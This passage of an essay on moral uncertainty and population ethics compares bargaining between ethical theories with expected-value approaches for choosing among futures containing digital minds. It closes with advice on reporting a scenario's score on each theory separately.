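The same approach could divide computing power. Suppose someone gives equal credence to the total view and a critical-level view with a threshold of 10, and has the budget of 10^18 units from the earlier example. The total view's representative would run Basic minds on half the budget, and the critical-level view's representative would run Comfortable minds on the other half. If another design produced a mind at level 15 for 18 units, both representatives would do better by using the whole budget for it. The total-view score would rise from 7.5 × 10^17 to about 8.3 × 10^17, and the critical-level score would rise from −4.3 × 10^18 to about 2.8 × 10^17.

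Without such a design, no deal would be acceptable to both representatives. Even if the total view had only 5% of the credence, and so 5% of the resources, its representative would run enough Basic minds to make the whole outcome worse than nothing on the critical-level view. Dividing resources in proportion to credence is therefore a poor starting point when one side's project is a catastrophe on the other side's theory, though it is safe for charities that don't interfere with one another.

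Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find further problems with this method. The result depends heavily on what would happen if the theories failed to agree, but there is no fact about what that would be. The answer can also change if a person considers two decisions together instead of one at a time. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a million dollars on homeless people or on preventing extinction. The total view has more at stake in the second choice, and common-sense morality has more at stake in the first. If Jenny considers the choices together, she can compromise by following each theory where it has more at stake, but if she considers them separately, she flips a coin for each. The method can also rate flipping a coin for a whole budget as highly as dividing it, which isn't what people usually want from a compromise.

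The bargaining approach is less prone to fanaticism than maximising expected moral value, but it doesn't avoid it entirely. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the approach inferior to at least one version of maximising expected value. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which is better.

### A future that comes first on all four theories

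The choice between these methods doesn't matter if one option is best on every theory. If building digital minds raised existing people's welfare from 50 to 51, instead of lowering it to 49, High would come first or joint first on all four theories. It would then have the highest expected moral value with any common unit and any credences, as long as at least one of the total, average and critical-level views had some credence. Following one's favourite theory would always permit High, and the representatives would have nothing to bargain over.

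Agreement among only some of the theories is less reassuring. *Repugnance and replacement* suggests first ruling out any option that every theory in a chosen set ranks below some other option, then choosing the remaining option that is best for those who will exist anyway. If the set contains the total, average and critical-level views, this procedure rules out Human-only before it considers the interests of existing people, and so selects the original High future.

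The post gives a harsher example with two futures. In the first, about a trillion humans have excellent lives at level 1,000. In the second, the eight billion existing humans die early with lives at level 10, and eleven trillion artificial minds live at level 10,000. The total, average and critical-level views all rank the second future higher. A procedure that requires only agreement among these views would therefore select the second future, even though it involves killing everyone now alive.

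Raising existing people to 51 removes that conflict, but other things could still upset the agreement:

- **Miserable minds.** With a gain of only one point per human, necessitarianism with the asymmetry would put Human-only first again if more than one in five million of the digital minds lived at −50. The other three theories are far less sensitive. MacAskill estimates in *Better Futures* that uncertainty about morality should lead us to give suffering perhaps four to ten times as much weight as happiness. Even with ten times the weight, about one mind in six would have to live at −50 before the total view stopped favouring High.
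- **Better options for humans.** If unconscious software could raise humans to 52, necessitarianism would rank that future above High. The four theories agree only about the options on the list.
- **Mediocre digital lives.** If the minds lived only as well as those in Middling or Low, the theories could disagree again.
- **Unequal gains.** An average of 51 could hide a million people who lose badly. Necessitarianism would still approve, because it adds up welfare, but a strong person-affecting view might not rank the futures at all.

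The agreement is also limited to the four theories. Bader's view still doesn't rank High against Human-only, and a theory that gives priority to preventing misery could rank High below Human-only if the happy minds in High suffer at all.

### What to report when grading a scenario

Someone grading a scenario should give its score on each theory separately, next to the scores of the alternatives, because a single expected value can depend almost entirely on small differences in credence. Suppose someone has 50% credence in necessitarianism, 46% in the total view and 4% in a critical level of 10. The expected value of Low is then about 10^14 higher than that of Human-only. Moving two percentage points from the total view to the critical-level view makes it about 10^14 lower than that of Human-only. Each of these gaps is 200 times the value of the Human-only future on the total view, and nobody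 can measure their credences to within two percentage points.

The scores are only useful with the estimates behind them: how many digital minds there would be, how well they would live, what share would be miserable and how badly, and what existing people would gain or lose. The report should also say where the ranking changes, so that readers can compare those points with their own beliefs. The ranking of Low against Human-only changes at an averaged critical level of about 1. For High, the ranking changes at about 100 on critical-level views, and on necessitarianism it depends on whether existing people end up above or below 50. If the grader combines the scores, the report should state the credences, the common unit and the options compared, and list any theory that gave no ranking instead of scoring it as zero.
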